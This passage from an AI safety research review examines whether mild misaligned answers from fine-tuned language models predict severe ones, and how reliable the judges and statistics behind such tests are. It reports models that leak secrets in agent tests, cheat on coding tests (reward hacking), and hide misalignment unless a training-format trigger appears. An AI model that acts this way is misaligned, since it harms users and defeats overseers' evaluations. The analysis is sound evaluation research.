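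The safety questions also show how a severe answer can come from the same habit as a mild one. A model that has learned to give careless advice may make one user miss out on a job interview and tell another to wait and see about the battery. If so, the severity depends mostly on the question, and testers can measure it directly by asking about serious situations instead of extrapolating from trivial ones. This makes the link between mild and severe answers more plausible when the model gives bad advice in reply to a request for help, but not when it brings up violence unprompted, as when it suggests having the husband killed.

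How badly a model will answer a question after fine-tuning is partly predictable beforehand. Zhang and colleagues recorded the internal activity that each question produced in the model before fine-tuning, and used it to predict the average harmlessness score on that question afterwards. Their predictions explained between 22% and 52% of the variance between questions. Certain questions tended to get better answers from all the models built on the same original model, but the pattern differed somewhat between models because the scores also depend on other things, including the training data.

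Short lists of questions also make comparisons between models unreliable. In the experiments with different training schedules, runs that had learned the financial data better usually had lower scores, but there were exceptions where the better-trained run scored higher. The largest such gap in harmlessness was 18.8 points with 24 typical user questions, but only 4.1 points with 200. The model had already answered every question 50 times, so collecting more answers to the same 24 questions would not have fixed the problem.

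### Grading answers by kind

A judge can also label answers by what is wrong with them. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) did this in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, a study of character training, which teaches a model to follow a written constitution. Their models differ from those trained on narrow bad data, but they used the eight Betley questions and counted mild and severe answers separately.

The researchers started from gpt-oss-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model, and trained it on three constitutions with the same five rules: avoid harm, be honest, don't game evaluations, prefer certain cheeses and favour America. One constitution gave no reasons for the rules ("bare rules"), another gave only the reason that the constitution assigned them ("assigned rules"), and the third derived the first four from American interests ("value-grounded rules"). The training used synthetic documents, example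 answers and finally reinforcement learning, in which a judge rewarded answers that followed the constitution.

Each model then answered each Betley question 25 times. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled what was wrong with each answer and how openly the problem appeared. An answer was "egregious" if its problem belonged to a serious category, such as harmful activities, political extremism or AI supremacy, and was either open or deliberately concealed. It was "subtle" if a problem of this kind appeared only faintly, or if the problem was less serious, such as a politically sensitive opinion outside the mainstream. Like the usual alignment score, the two grades combine how serious a problem is with how strongly it appears, but here the two can be separated using the judge's labels.

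The team also ran an agent test, in which the model worked as an assistant with access to a company's emails and could leak secrets, blackmail someone or let someone die.

| Model | Egregious answers | Subtle answers | Harmful actions as an agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original gpt-oss-20b | 0% | 1.0% | 2.4% |
| Value-grounded rules | 0% | 40.5% | 3.7% |
| Bare rules | 0% | 32.5% | 6.5% |
| Assigned rules | 0% | 15.0% | 9.6% |

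The rate of subtle answers rose from 1% to as much as 40.5% without a single egregious answer. Among the three trained models, the one with the fewest subtle answers took harmful actions most often. The assigned-rules and bare-rules models, but not the value-grounded model, took harmful actions more often than the original by a margin that chance is unlikely to explain. Almost all of these actions must have been leaks, because no model blackmailed anyone and models chose to let someone die in only 2 of 1,676 runs.

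The reversed order depends a good deal on what counted as subtle, so it is weaker evidence against a precursor than it looks. In the value-grounded model, 74 of the 81 subtle answers were politically sensitive, and when Khursheed and colleagues read the answers, they found the judge somewhat too strict about pro-American opinions. In the bare-rules model, 36 of the 65 subtle answers were politically sensitive. Without the political answers, the subtle rates are 3.5% for the value-grounded model and 14.5% for the bare-rules model, which ranks the two models as the agent test did. Two models can't establish much, but a precursor that leaves out opinions may well work better than one that counts every fault.

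Another of their experiments shows that the severe rate itself can be misleading. They rewarded the original gpt-oss-20b for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, it gave seriously harmful answers to 82% of new requests in this form, up from 8%. On the Betley questions, the egregious rate was at most 0.5% after every such training run. These innocent questions didn't bring out the behaviour, which fits the earlier evidence that models volunteer harm and comply with harmful requests through different mechanisms.

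In their study of personas, Wang and colleagues at OpenAI used a stricter grader than the usual alignment score. It counted only malicious or illegal content as misaligned, not answers that were merely wrong or careless. Its rate is therefore closer to a rate of severe answers than the usual misalignment rate is, and comparing the two across studies would confuse differences between models with differences in definition. Running both graders on the same answers would be more useful because it would give a broad rate and a severe rate for each model.

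### How reliable the judges are

All of these results depend on judges, and the best check on them by behaviour comes from Domingues and colleagues. One person labelled 425 answers without seeing the judges' scores, and the team compared these labels with the judges' verdicts. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Correcting for chance matters most when misaligned answers are rare. Suppose a person and a judge agree on 90% of answers. If each calls half the answers misaligned, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, and kappa is 0.8. If each calls only 10% misaligned, chance alone would produce 82% agreement, and kappa is 0.44.

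The final panel had two judges, Llama-3.1-70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Their average kappas over the eight behaviours were 0.59 and 0.60, but the behaviours differed a lot:

| Behaviour | Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4.1 mini |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-human statements | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| Hallucination | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Dangerous content | 0.53 | 0.70 |
| Deception | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 0.30 | 0.30 |

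Agreement was lowest on weapons of mass destruction, arguably the gravest behaviour on the list. Each behaviour had only about 22 labelled answers, so the 95% interval for weapons is wide, from −0.03 to about 0.63. The judges may be reasonably good at assessing this behaviour or no better than chance.

The two language-model judges agreed with each other more than with the human annotator. Their kappa averaged 0.80 and was 0.69 on weapons. Either the judges share some mistakes or the annotator made some, and one person's labels aren't enough to tell which. Agreement between two language models is weak evidence that both are right.

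The labelled answers included extra hard cases, such as refusals and answers on which earlier judges had disagreed. On the labels that Domingues and colleagues used to choose their judges, weighting the answers back to their normal proportions lowered kappa from 0.74 to 0.59 for Llama and from 0.62 to 0.53 for GPT-4.1 mini. We might have expected agreement to rise, since the weighting reduces the share of hard cases. These figures are rough because the weighting left the equivalent of only about 35 answers.

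A bigger gap in this evidence is that the kappas measure whether judge and person agree that an answer is misaligned, not how severe they think it is. A judge could be good at separating scores above 30 from scores below it and still be unable to tell a 25 from a 5, and a severe share depends on that distinction. Khursheed and colleagues had a second language model check four of their measures, with kappas of 0.88 to 0.99, but those four did not include the subtle and egregious grades.

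Gupta and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on unpopular aesthetic preferences, with no harmful content. The misalignment rate for the same answers ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on the judge and on whether borderline scores counted. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini as the judge, under the same scoring rule, raised the rate from 3.7% to 8.0%. A factor for converting the rate of mild answers into the rate of severe ones would therefore be valid only for the judge used to calculate it.

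With the usual weighted scores, this model was misaligned in 5.9% of its coherent answers. Another, trained on correct answers with a scatological theme, was misaligned in 4.5%. An earlier study reported 4.0% for a model trained on misaligned code. So unusual training data alone may produce a rate of around 5%, although the experiment can't show whether the models had become less safe or just less capable. If these background misaligned answers are mostly mild, they have the same effect as the wrongly marked answers in the earlier switching example, and no fixed factor will convert a misalignment rate into a severe rate.

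The same paper criticises the standard judge prompt for its warning that the model might be harmful, which could push scores down. Paulo and colleagues removed the warning and found the scores barely changed. But their prompt still included an instruction not to miss any harmful cases, so the test addresses only part of the objection.

### False alarms among rare answers

Even a good judge can badly misestimate the rate of severe answers when they are rare. Suppose that 0.1% of a model's answers are severe, and that the judge catches 80% of these and wrongly flags 0.5% of the others. Out of 100,000 answers, 100 are severe and the judge flags 80 of them. It also flags about 500 of the other 99,900. The reported severe rate is 0.58%, nearly six times the true rate, and 86% of the flagged answers are false alarms.

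The false alarms also hide differences between models. If the true rate doubles to 0.2%, the reported rate only rises from 0.58% to 0.66%.

Which answers the judge wrongly flags as severe matters even more for the prediction question. A mildly misaligned answer is surely easier to mistake for a severe one than a good answer is. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 2% of mild answers and 0.1% of aligned ones, and two models both have a true severe rate of 0.1%. If one model gives mild answers 5% of the time and the other 30%, their reported severe rates will be 0.27% and 0.75%. Across many such models, the mild rate would appear to predict the severe rate very well, even though the true severe rate is the same in all of them.

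In principle, a tester can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In the original example, the corrected rate is (0.58% − 0.5%) / (80% − 0.5%), or 0.1%. But the correction requires a very accurate false-alarm rate. If the judge actually flags 0.55% of the other answers and the tester assumes 0.5%, the corrected rate is 0.16% instead of 0.1%. People would have to check about 76,000 answers to measure a false-alarm rate of 0.5% to within 0.05 percentage points.

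Having people read only the answers that the judge flags takes much less work, since in the example it flags about 580 out of 100,000. The reported rate then falls to 0.08%, which is slightly too low because the judge missed 20 severe answers. A stable miss rate has little effect on comparisons between models, however. For rare misbehaviour, Gupta and colleagues also recommend stating the base rate and discussing statistical significance when there are only a few positive cases.

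### What an empty test rules out

Even a test that finds no severe answers puts a limit on how common they can be. If a fraction p of answers is severe, the chance of seeing none in n independent answers is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound of roughly 3/n, the highest rate that the test leaves plausible.

Khursheed and colleagues' agent test had 720 runs per model. If none of the 720 answers is severe, the upper bound on the severe rate is about 0.4%, so a service that gives a million answers a day could still give up to about 4,000 severe ones. For the 200 answers behind each egregious rate in the table above, the bound is 1.5%. Lowering the bound to 0.01% takes about 30,000 answers without a severe one, unless testers use sampling methods designed for rare outputs.

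These bounds assume a perfect judge. If the judge catches only 80% of severe answers, the bound for 720 answers rises from 0.42% to 0.52%.

They also assume that every answer offered the same opportunity for severe behaviour. Only about 240 of the 720 agent runs gave the model a chance to let someone die, so even if it never did, the upper bound for that behaviour would be 1.2%. The Betley questions have the same problem. If only one of the eight can elicit a severe answer, asking each of them 25 times gives only 25 chances to see one, and the severe rate on that question could be as high as 11%.

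The share of misaligned answers that are severe is just as hard to estimate. If 144 of the 720 answers are misaligned and none of them is severe, that share could still be as high as 2%. A tester who used this model to forecast a second one with a misalignment rate of 40% could not rule out that 0.8% of the second model's answers would be severe.

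## Evidence from comparing models and training sets

No published study seems to have counted mild and severe answers separately in a large set of narrowly fine-tuned models and tried to predict one count from the other. The nearest substitute is EMERGE, Domingues and colleagues' benchmark of eight behaviours. They trained eight open-weight models on thirteen sets of bad data and gave all 104 resulting models the same test. They did not set out to predict severe answers, but their results bear on both the strength and gravity versions of the question.

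### How EMERGE measures a change

The models come from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral families, with 4 to 70 billion parameters. Some of the training sets contain insecure code, wrong maths answers or bad advice on subjects such as medicine, law and careers. Others teach a trait directly, such as sycophancy, hallucination or malice. Where a set came in several versions, the team used the most overt one. They trained each model on each set with a single seed.

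The test has 3,202 items, about 400 for each behaviour. Domingues and colleagues leave out any item whose subject appears in the training data. A model trained on insecure code, for example, gets no requests to write malware. If fewer than 100 items remain for a behaviour, they drop that behaviour for that training set. Most of the items on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are classed as science, so four of the thirteen training sets have no weapons result. One of the four is the set that teaches malice, which might have raised the weapons rate more than any other.

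The team reports changes in each behaviour's rate, scaled by the room that was left for the rate to rise:

shift = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

A shift of 0 means no change, and a shift of 1 means every answer now shows the behaviour. For example, before fine-tuning, Gemma-4-31B gave deceptive answers 70.3% of the time on the deception items, which press a model to deny a fact. The rate could therefore rise by at most 29.7 percentage points. It rose by 12.3 points on average, a shift of 12.3/29.7, or about 0.41. The same rise from a starting rate of zero would be a shift of 0.12.

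The scaling can reverse a comparison. In Llama-3.3-70B, anti-human statements rose more than deception (35.4 points against 23.7), but their scaled shift is smaller (0.35 against 0.45). A tester who wants to know how often a model will do something harmful needs the rates themselves, so the large scaled shifts in deception deserve somewhat less weight.

Matched controls show that the bad answers, rather than fine-tuning itself, cause most of the change. The average shift was 0.233 after training on bad data and −0.023 after training on harmless data. For twelve of the thirteen sets, the harmless version used the same prompts. The exception is insecure code, whose control is a set of secure code with different prompts. Ministral-3-14B shifted by 0.275 after training on secure code, while no other control model shifted by more than 0.090. Some of the apparent effect of insecure code may therefore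 come from training on any code.

### Weak and strong forms of the same behaviour

Domingues and colleagues tried cut-offs of 10, 20, 40 and 50 besides the usual 30, and combined each with three coherence cut-offs. A cut-off of 50 includes many partial cases, and lowering it to 10 leaves only strong ones.

The order of the eight models hardly changed. Its rank correlation with the order in the main analysis never fell below 0.976, which is the value that a single swap of two neighbours produces:

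1 − (6 × 2) / (8 × 63) = 0.976

All the swaps were among four models with similar average shifts, between 0.197 and 0.236. So the models that showed more of these behaviours in any form also showed more of them in strong form.

This is weaker support for prediction than it looks from the number, because the models outside the middle group are far apart. Llama-3.3-70B's shift is 30% larger than the next largest, and Ministral's is 85% larger than Llama's. With gaps this large, the share of strong answers could vary considerably between models without changing their order.

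The counts also overlap, since every answer that scores below 10 also scores below 50. For every model except Qwen3.8-27B, which barely changed, the standard deviation of the average shift across the fifteen combinations of cut-offs was only 3% to 12% of its mean. Even at 12%, the shift at a cut-off of 10 must be at least about two-thirds of the shift at 50. Most of the extra answers that count as misaligned under the loosest cut-off therefore also count under the strictest, so the sweep is mostly comparing the same answers.

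In these models, strongly misaligned answers are common and partly misaligned ones are the minority, as we'd expect from switching. But the scoring rules may exaggerate the pattern. For four of the behaviours, the judge compares the answer with a correct one, so a plainly wrong answer tends to score near 0 even if the matter is trivial. Strong answers that make up most of the misaligned ones are also very different from the one-in-100,000 failure that worries safety testers.

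The order also comes from averages over thirteen training sets, and it is less consistent across individual sets. When Domingues and colleagues ranked the models separately for each set, the average correlation between rankings was 0.80, and the lowest was 0.33, between the maths and medical sets.

The judges scored nearly five million answers for this study, which should be plenty for a proper test across all 104 models, with separate score bands and separate questions.

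### Minor and grave behaviours

EMERGE is more informative about severity, because each behaviour has its own items and the behaviours differ in how much harm they could do. Domingues and colleagues looked for common factors in the eight shifts, meaning the combinations of behaviours that varied most across the fine-tuned models. The largest factor explained 77.5% of the variation, and all eight behaviours rose with it. If the behaviours were unrelated, the largest factor would explain little more than an eighth.

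The factor partly measures how strongly fine-tuning affects each model. The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The Qwen model may have changed so little because the adapter reached the attention components in only 16 of its 64 layers. A model that hardly changes will have small shifts on every behaviour, mild or severe, and this alone makes shifts on different behaviours correlate across models.

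Before calculating the factor, the team also subtracted each training set's average from the results of the eight models trained on it, leaving only the differences between models that saw the same data. The 77.5% is therefore good evidence that models more susceptible on minor matters are usually more susceptible on grave ones, but not that two training sets produce the same mix.

The next table gives each behaviour's rank correlation with the overall shift, first for all fine-tuned models and then for the eight trained on insecure code.

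| Behaviour | All models | Insecure code only |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucination | 0.92 | 1.00 |
| Abusive content | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Discrimination | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| Anti-human statements | 0.89 | 0.98 |
| Dangerous content | 0.80 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.74 | 0.83 |
| Deception | 0.65 | −0.19 |
| Weapons | 0.59 | −0.14 |

All of these figures are somewhat too high because the overall shift is an average that includes the behaviour being compared with it. Even if eight behaviours were unrelated and varied equally, each would have a correlation of about 0.35 with their average.

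Weapons-related answers, the most serious on the list, follow the overall shift least. After fine-tuning on insecure code, the rank correlation between the two is −0.14, but with only eight models, this is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.8 to 0.65. A correlation across eight models has to reach about 0.74 to be significant at the 5% level. Of the nine training sets with a weapons result, eight have a positive correlation, but only two exceed 0.74: medical answers at 0.95 and political opinions at 0.98. Bad advice on education gives 0.24, and bad advice on careers gives 0.33.

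The type of question may explain some of this. About three-quarters of the weapons items are questions from a test of hazardous knowledge in biology and chemistry, and the rest are adversarial requests for weapons information. All of them measure whether a model complies with a request. Orgad and colleagues found that compliance with harmful requests and volunteered harm depend on different weights, which would lead us to expect a weak link.

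The dangerous-content items are also direct requests, and their correlation with the overall shift varies widely with the training data. It is 0.80 overall, which seems to count against this explanation, but it was only between 0.36 and 0.57 after training on wrong answers about cars, careers, education, finance, law and science. For abusive content, the correlation was at least 0.90 after the same six sets. For dangerous content, it was 0.98 and 0.95 after the sets that teach malice and hallucination. A model's general misbehaviour seems less closely linked to its willingness to help with crimes after training on careless advice than after training on malice.

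Measurement problems could also have weakened the weapons correlation. The judges agreed with the human annotator least on weapons, and random judging errors push a correlation towards zero. The models also differed little on weapons, with seven of the eight showing an average shift of 0.08 or less. The true link may well be stronger than 0.59, but it would be hard to establish with these data.

The published averages allow a rough version of the missing test. Hallucination is a fairly minor fault in most conversations, while helping with weapons is a grave one, and no answer counts towards both rates. The table shows the average rise in each rate, in percentage points, across the nine or ten training sets that have a result.

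| Model | Hallucination | Weapons | Weapons rise per 10 points of hallucination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 50.5 | 16.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 33.4 | 7.7 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20.1 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 18.7 | 5.0 | 2.7 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 15.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 14.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.2 | 0.0 | – |
| Gemma-4-31B | 0.1 | −0.1 | – |

Ranking the models by the minor fault gives almost the same order as ranking them by the severe one, with a rank correlation of 0.95, or 0.87 using the scaled shifts. The minor fault is less useful for predicting the size of the rise in the severe one. Applying the ratio between the two from Gemma-3-4B to Ministral predicts a rise of about 7 points in weapons answers, but the actual rise was 16.

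Averaging makes the ranking look more reliable than it is, though, because it smooths out noise and differences between training sets. The ranking also depends heavily on two models that changed a lot and two that barely changed. A tester usually has one model and one training set, and the link can then be as weak as it was for career and education advice.

A precursor can also fail to predict worse behavior because it is already near its ceiling. Khursheed and colleagues rewarded gpt-oss-20b for cheating on coding tasks, then tested it on tasks that can't be solved honestly because the tests contradict the instructions. Its cheating rate on one set of these rose from 3% to 38%. They also tested it on much pettier temptations, such as writing a thank-you note when the prompt reveals that the score depends on the number of phrases like "grateful". Cheating on those rose only slightly, so it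 gave little sign of the change in coding. The model had often cheated on them before the training, which left less room for an increase, and they were also less like the training tasks.

### Models with the same misalignment rate

Domingues and colleagues also asked all 104 models the eight Betley questions. The misalignment rate on these questions correlated at 0.84 with the overall shift on EMERGE, and the rate on a longer list of 56 questions correlated at 0.90. The questions differ from those in EMERGE, so overlap can't explain these correlations. They are the study's best evidence that a short general test shows roughly how far a model has changed. They don't show that mild answers alone would correlate as strongly, because the Betley rate counts both mild and severe ones.

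The Betley rate explained 79% of the variance in anti-human statements and 77% in hallucination, but only 43% in sycophancy and 28% in deception. The result for anti-human statements is encouraging because they made up no more than 0.6% of any model's answers before fine-tuning. But the items test whether the model agrees with statements in favour of AI power or against human oversight. Some of the Betley questions invite the same kind of opinion, so the forecast does not have to generalise far. Agreeing with such a statement is also very different from acting on it.

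The team compared pairs of fine-tuned models to see what the Betley rate leaves out. They treated rates within 0.05 of each other as similar, and they describe 1,317 pairs as having identical rates. The median difference in overall shift was 0.041 for these pairs, compared with 0.243 for pairs with different rates. But in 68% of the same-rate pairs, at least one individual behaviour differed by more than 0.20. The median for the largest difference in a pair was 0.28, four times what the team got by testing a single model on different random samples of the items.

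The 68% probably overstates the practical problem. Among pairs with a gap above 0.20, the largest gap was in deception for 63% and in discrimination for another 21%. Models start with high deception rates, so a small change in the rate produces a large shift. For a model that starts at 60%, a shift of 0.20 is a rise of only 8 percentage points. Weapons and dangerous content seldom showed the largest gap, but this is little reassurance about weapons, because most weapons shifts were too small for two models to differ by 0.20.

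Asking more questions of the same kind doesn't help much. The eight Betley questions leave 40.5% of the variance in the models' behaviour profiles unexplained, and the 56 questions leave 35.8%. A tester with a fixed budget would probably learn more from a few questions about each behaviour that matters than from a long general list.

Comparisons between training sets show the same weakness. In 21% of the possible pairs, the set with the higher Betley rate had the smaller overall shift. For example, the sycophancy data produced an average shift of 0.33, more than twice the shift from wrong financial advice, but its Betley rate was slightly lower (0.17 versus 0.18).

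Profiles were more alike among the most misaligned models. Five models with Betley rates between 0.45 and 0.48 had very similar profiles, perhaps because they had little room to differ. Profiles differed most among the models with low or moderate rates, which made up 86 of the 104 and which a tester might be tempted to declare safe.

### A low rate as reassurance

Two training sets had an average Betley rate of 0.00 but still changed the models in other ways. Training on insecure code shifted discrimination by 0.18. The discrimination items describe a situation with two people and ask a question the description doesn't answer. After the training, the models were more likely to answer with a stereotype. Training on wrong maths answers shifted deception by 0.31.

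The two cases show that a model can score zero on the usual questions while its behaviour elsewhere has clearly worsened, but the evidence has three limits. Insecure code is the training set without a closely matched control, so training on code in general may have caused some of the discrimination shift. If each model answered each Betley question ten times, as with the benchmark's other open-ended items, each zero comes from only 80 answers and is consistent with a true rate of up to 3.7%. Discrimination and deception on test items are also not the catastrophic failures that a precursor should predict.

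Self-description, another precursor that is easy to measure, has given mixed results. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) describes models of three sizes that became harmful after training on trivia or code and improved after further training. The models' stated intentions and self-ratings closely followed the harmfulness of their answers, both as it rose and as it fell.

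That seems to conflict with the three harmful models that always identified with an aligned AI. But when Weckauff and colleagues asked those models to rate themselves from 0 (aligned) to 1 (misaligned), their ratings were between 0.28 and 0.41, compared with 0.04 for the original model. The scale revealed a change that the choice between two descriptions had missed, though the ratings were still low for models that gave harmful answers so readily.

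Misbehaviour can also be confined to a subject that the general questions don't cover. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models on harmless material where a behaviour was appropriate, such as choosing farm animals by sex for breeding. They then asked about a subject where the same behaviour would be wrong, such as gender equality at work. One Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 34.4% of the gender-equality questions, up from 0.6%, but to 0.0% of the Betley questions.

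The team found the same pattern with privacy and, less clearly, with physical safety, where the Llama models had already done badly before the training. Betley rates never rose above 2.0%, while rates in the affected subject were between 11.9% and 51.1%. This training data contained no bad answers, and the team wrote the test questions to resemble it, so the result doesn't carry over directly to models trained on bad advice. But it does show that a model with a low Betley rate can be misaligned much more often in a particular subject. Bakman and colleagues also tried two other general tests of harmless questions that models may mistake for harmful ones, and found little with either.

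A low rate can be misleading even on the Betley questions. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained Qwen, Llama and Gemma models entirely on bad advice, and every training prompt included an instruction to put the answer between two tags. After training on bad medical advice, the three models gave misaligned answers to the plain Betley questions 0.0%, 0.2% and 1.0% of the time. With the tag instruction added, the rates were 22.8%, 13.0% and 12.2%. Paraphrased instructions still produced rates of 10% to 11% in the Qwen model, about half the original rate, so the effect didn't require the exact wording.

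The effect was weaker for financial advice, where the models already gave misaligned answers to plain questions between 6% and 16% of the time. A developer who knows the format of the training prompts can repeat the test in that format, but an outside tester usually has only the plain rate. Across Saxena's nine combinations of model and topic, the rates with and without the instruction have a rank correlation of 0.61, below the roughly 0.70 needed for statistical significance with nine cases. The Qwen model trained on medical advice had the lowest plain rate, zero. With the instruction, it was misaligned slightly more often than the Llama model trained on financial advice, whose plain rate was nearly 14%.

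## Evidence from repeated runs, checkpoints and model sizes

Domingues and colleagues trained each model once on each set of bad data, so we can't tell from their results how much repeated runs would differ. Schreiber and Goldstein trained twelve open-weight models, with 4 to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and separately on secure code, using two seeds for each. They also retrained GPT-4o. Each model then completed 240 sentences three times. A typical sentence begins "When my existence is threatened, I would". A judge scored every completion from 0 to 10, where 10 is fully aligned.

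### The same training with a new seed

The table shows how many points lower the insecure-code model scored, on average, than the secure-code model. Differences in brackets are not statistically significant. The twelfth model, Llama-3.1-8B, has a result for only one seed.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | First seed | Second seed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 671 | 3.06 | 4.42 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 | 1.02 | 1.21 |
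| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 671 | (1.34) | 2.29 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 70 | (0.99) | 2.06 |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 30 | (0.34) | 1.00 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 120 | (0.11) | (0.35) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 30 | (0.29) | (0.24) |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 8 | (0.22) | (0.18) |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 4 | (−0.28) | (0.28) |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 70 | (0.33) | −0.37 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 20 | (−1.46) | (−0.48) |

Only two of the twelve models became misaligned on both seeds, and three more did so on one. The seeds agree better than these counts suggest, since the same five models ranked highest on both and the rank correlation between the two sets of results is 0.83. Llama-3.1-70B narrowly missed significance on the first seed (p = 0.051). That p-value implies a standard error of about 0.5 points, and if the second run was similarly noisy, the model's two results differ by only about 1.5 standard errors. Schreiber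 and Goldstein excluded completions that the judge classified as code, which may have left some models with few usable completions.

DeepSeek-V3.1 is more likely to show a real difference between seeds. Its second result is 44% larger than its first, and sampling noise would not produce a gap that large if most of its 720 completions were usable.

The mild rate can vary between seeds and still help predict severe answers, because a tester measures it on the model that will be released. The prediction would be less reliable if the severe share changed from seed to seed, but no published study seems to report mild and severe counts separately for each run.

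Pooling answers across seeds can also make an estimate look more precise than it is. Nadaf reports a misalignment rate of 27.7% for a 14-billion-parameter model, based on three seeds and 2,100 answers. If those answers were independent, the 95% interval would be 25.8% to 29.6%. Nadaf's interval is wider, at 21.3% to 34.6%, because it accounts for the tendency of answers to the same question to resemble each other.

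The misalignment rate on a single question can fall while the overall rate rises. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on several mixtures of insecure code and harmless chat, with three to six seeds per mixture. When the test prompt imitated the coding tasks, the overall misalignment rate rose with the share of insecure code. But on the question about what the model would wish for, the rate sometimes fell as the share rose, and the intervals for the highest and lowest points did not overlap. If most of a model's severe answers came from one such question, its severe rate could fall while its overall rate rose, and running more seeds would not remove the discrepancy.

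Small changes to the training setup can affect misalignment more than the random seed does. Li and colleagues changed the format of training examples but kept their content, for example by turning medical advice into coding tasks and insecure code into advice. The misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. When Schreiber and Goldstein retrained GPT-4o on insecure code, 7.5% of its answers to the eight Betley questions were misaligned, compared with about 20% in the original study, although some of that gap may come from the judge.

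### Two measures on the same 23 runs

Schreiber and Goldstein come closest to a precursor test when they check their own definition of misalignment. They tested whether each insecure-code model was significantly worse than its secure-code partner, first by mean score and then by the share of completions scoring below 3. The same 7 of the 23 runs were significantly worse by both measures. After they corrected for multiple tests, 6 runs remained significantly worse by mean score and 5 by share. The results differed only for the second seed of Qwen3-30B-Base.

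This is good evidence that the choice of measure hardly affects which models count as misaligned, but much weaker evidence that one measure predicts the size of the other. The low-scoring completions are part of the mean, so the two measures overlap heavily. Two unrelated measures that each flagged 7 of the 23 runs would also agree on about 13 runs by chance, mostly ones that neither flagged. A yes-or-no verdict also doesn't distinguish a difference of 1.00 from one of 4.42.

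Suppose 10% of one model's completions fall from 9 to 0. The mean drops by 0.9, and the share below 3 rises by 10 percentage points. In another model, 5% fall from 9 to 1 and another 25% fall from 9 to 7. The mean again drops by 0.9, but the share below 3 rises by only 5 points. With 720 completions, either measure would easily show a change in both models, even though the first has twice as many low-scoring completions. The cut-off of 3 is also equivalent to the usual cut-off of 30 on a longer scale, so the share below it includes mildly misaligned completions as well as severe ones.

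The GPT-4o results give a rough picture of the answers above the cut-off. On the Betley questions, the insecure-code model had a mean alignment score of 84.1 out of 100, compared with 95.7 for the secure-code model. The 7.5% of answers that counted as misaligned would explain only about 7 points of the 11.6-point difference, even if they had all scored 0. More than a third of the difference therefore came from answers that got worse without counting as misaligned. Switching into a very bad mode wouldn't by itself lower the scores of those answers, so this model seems to have shifted somewhat too.

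The decline also varied widely by question. The gap was 32 points on the question about a wish and 30 on the one about ruling the world, but only 2 on the message from the user who has had enough of their husband. Despite the large gaps on the first two questions, the insecure-code model refused almost as often as the secure-code model on a test of openly harmful requests (98.1% compared with 99.0%).

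A proper test across seeds would need far more repeats. With two seeds, the correlation between mild and severe rates within a model is always 1 or −1, unless one of the rates doesn't change. Detecting a true correlation of 0.5 with 80% probability takes about 29 runs of the same model on the same data. Each run also needs many answers. If 0.5% of answers are severe, 720 answers will include three or four severe ones on average, and chance alone will often produce two in one run and six in the next. Such a test would be worth doing because repeating one experiment removes the differences between models and training sets that make behaviours look related in a comparison like EMERGE.

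### What appears first during training

The first misbehaviour to appear in these runs is the one the training teaches, writing insecure code. Schreiber and Goldstein saved about eight checkpoints per run and looked for the last one at which the insecure-code model was not yet significantly worse than its secure-code partner. At that checkpoint, the models in the seven runs that became misaligned had learned 93% of the insecure-coding skill on average, and never less than 75%.

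So writing insecure code comes before broad misalignment but predicts it poorly. Across checkpoints, progress on the insecure-code task had almost no correlation with alignment scores (0.07 on average). Cutting GPT-4o's learning rate to 3% of the default preserved 97.7% of its performance on this task but shrank its alignment gap from 2.38 points to 0.56.

Untruthfulness looks more promising as an early, milder warning. Schreiber and Goldstein suggest that behaviours closer to the training task degrade first, and they tested this with TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Truthfulness fell in 13 runs, while alignment fell in only 7. Truthfulness also followed progress on the training task much more closely than alignment did.

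The order within runs is less encouraging. Five runs lost both, and the table gives the last training step before each decline became significant.

| Run | Alignment | Truthfulness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, first seed | 8 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, second seed | 8 | 8 |
| Qwen3-235B, second seed | 12 | 36 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, second seed | 28 | 32 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, second seed | 36 | 3 |

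Truthfulness fell first in only one of the five runs that lost both truthfulness and alignment. Two other runs lost only alignment, and eight lost only truthfulness. TruthfulQA would therefore have given advance warning in one of the seven misaligned runs, and false alarms in eight runs that did not become broadly misaligned. In some runs the two drops were only one checkpoint apart, so their order could easily change on a repeat.

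The order was clearer after training on reckless medical advice, and alignment again declined first. All twelve models became misaligned, typically when the training loss (the error on the training examples) had completed about 39% of its total drop. Seven also became less truthful. Six of those seven had a safe checkpoint to measure from, and in those six truthfulness never declined before alignment. Many of the test sentences concern safety and harm, so reckless medical advice is much closer to them in subject than insecure code is.

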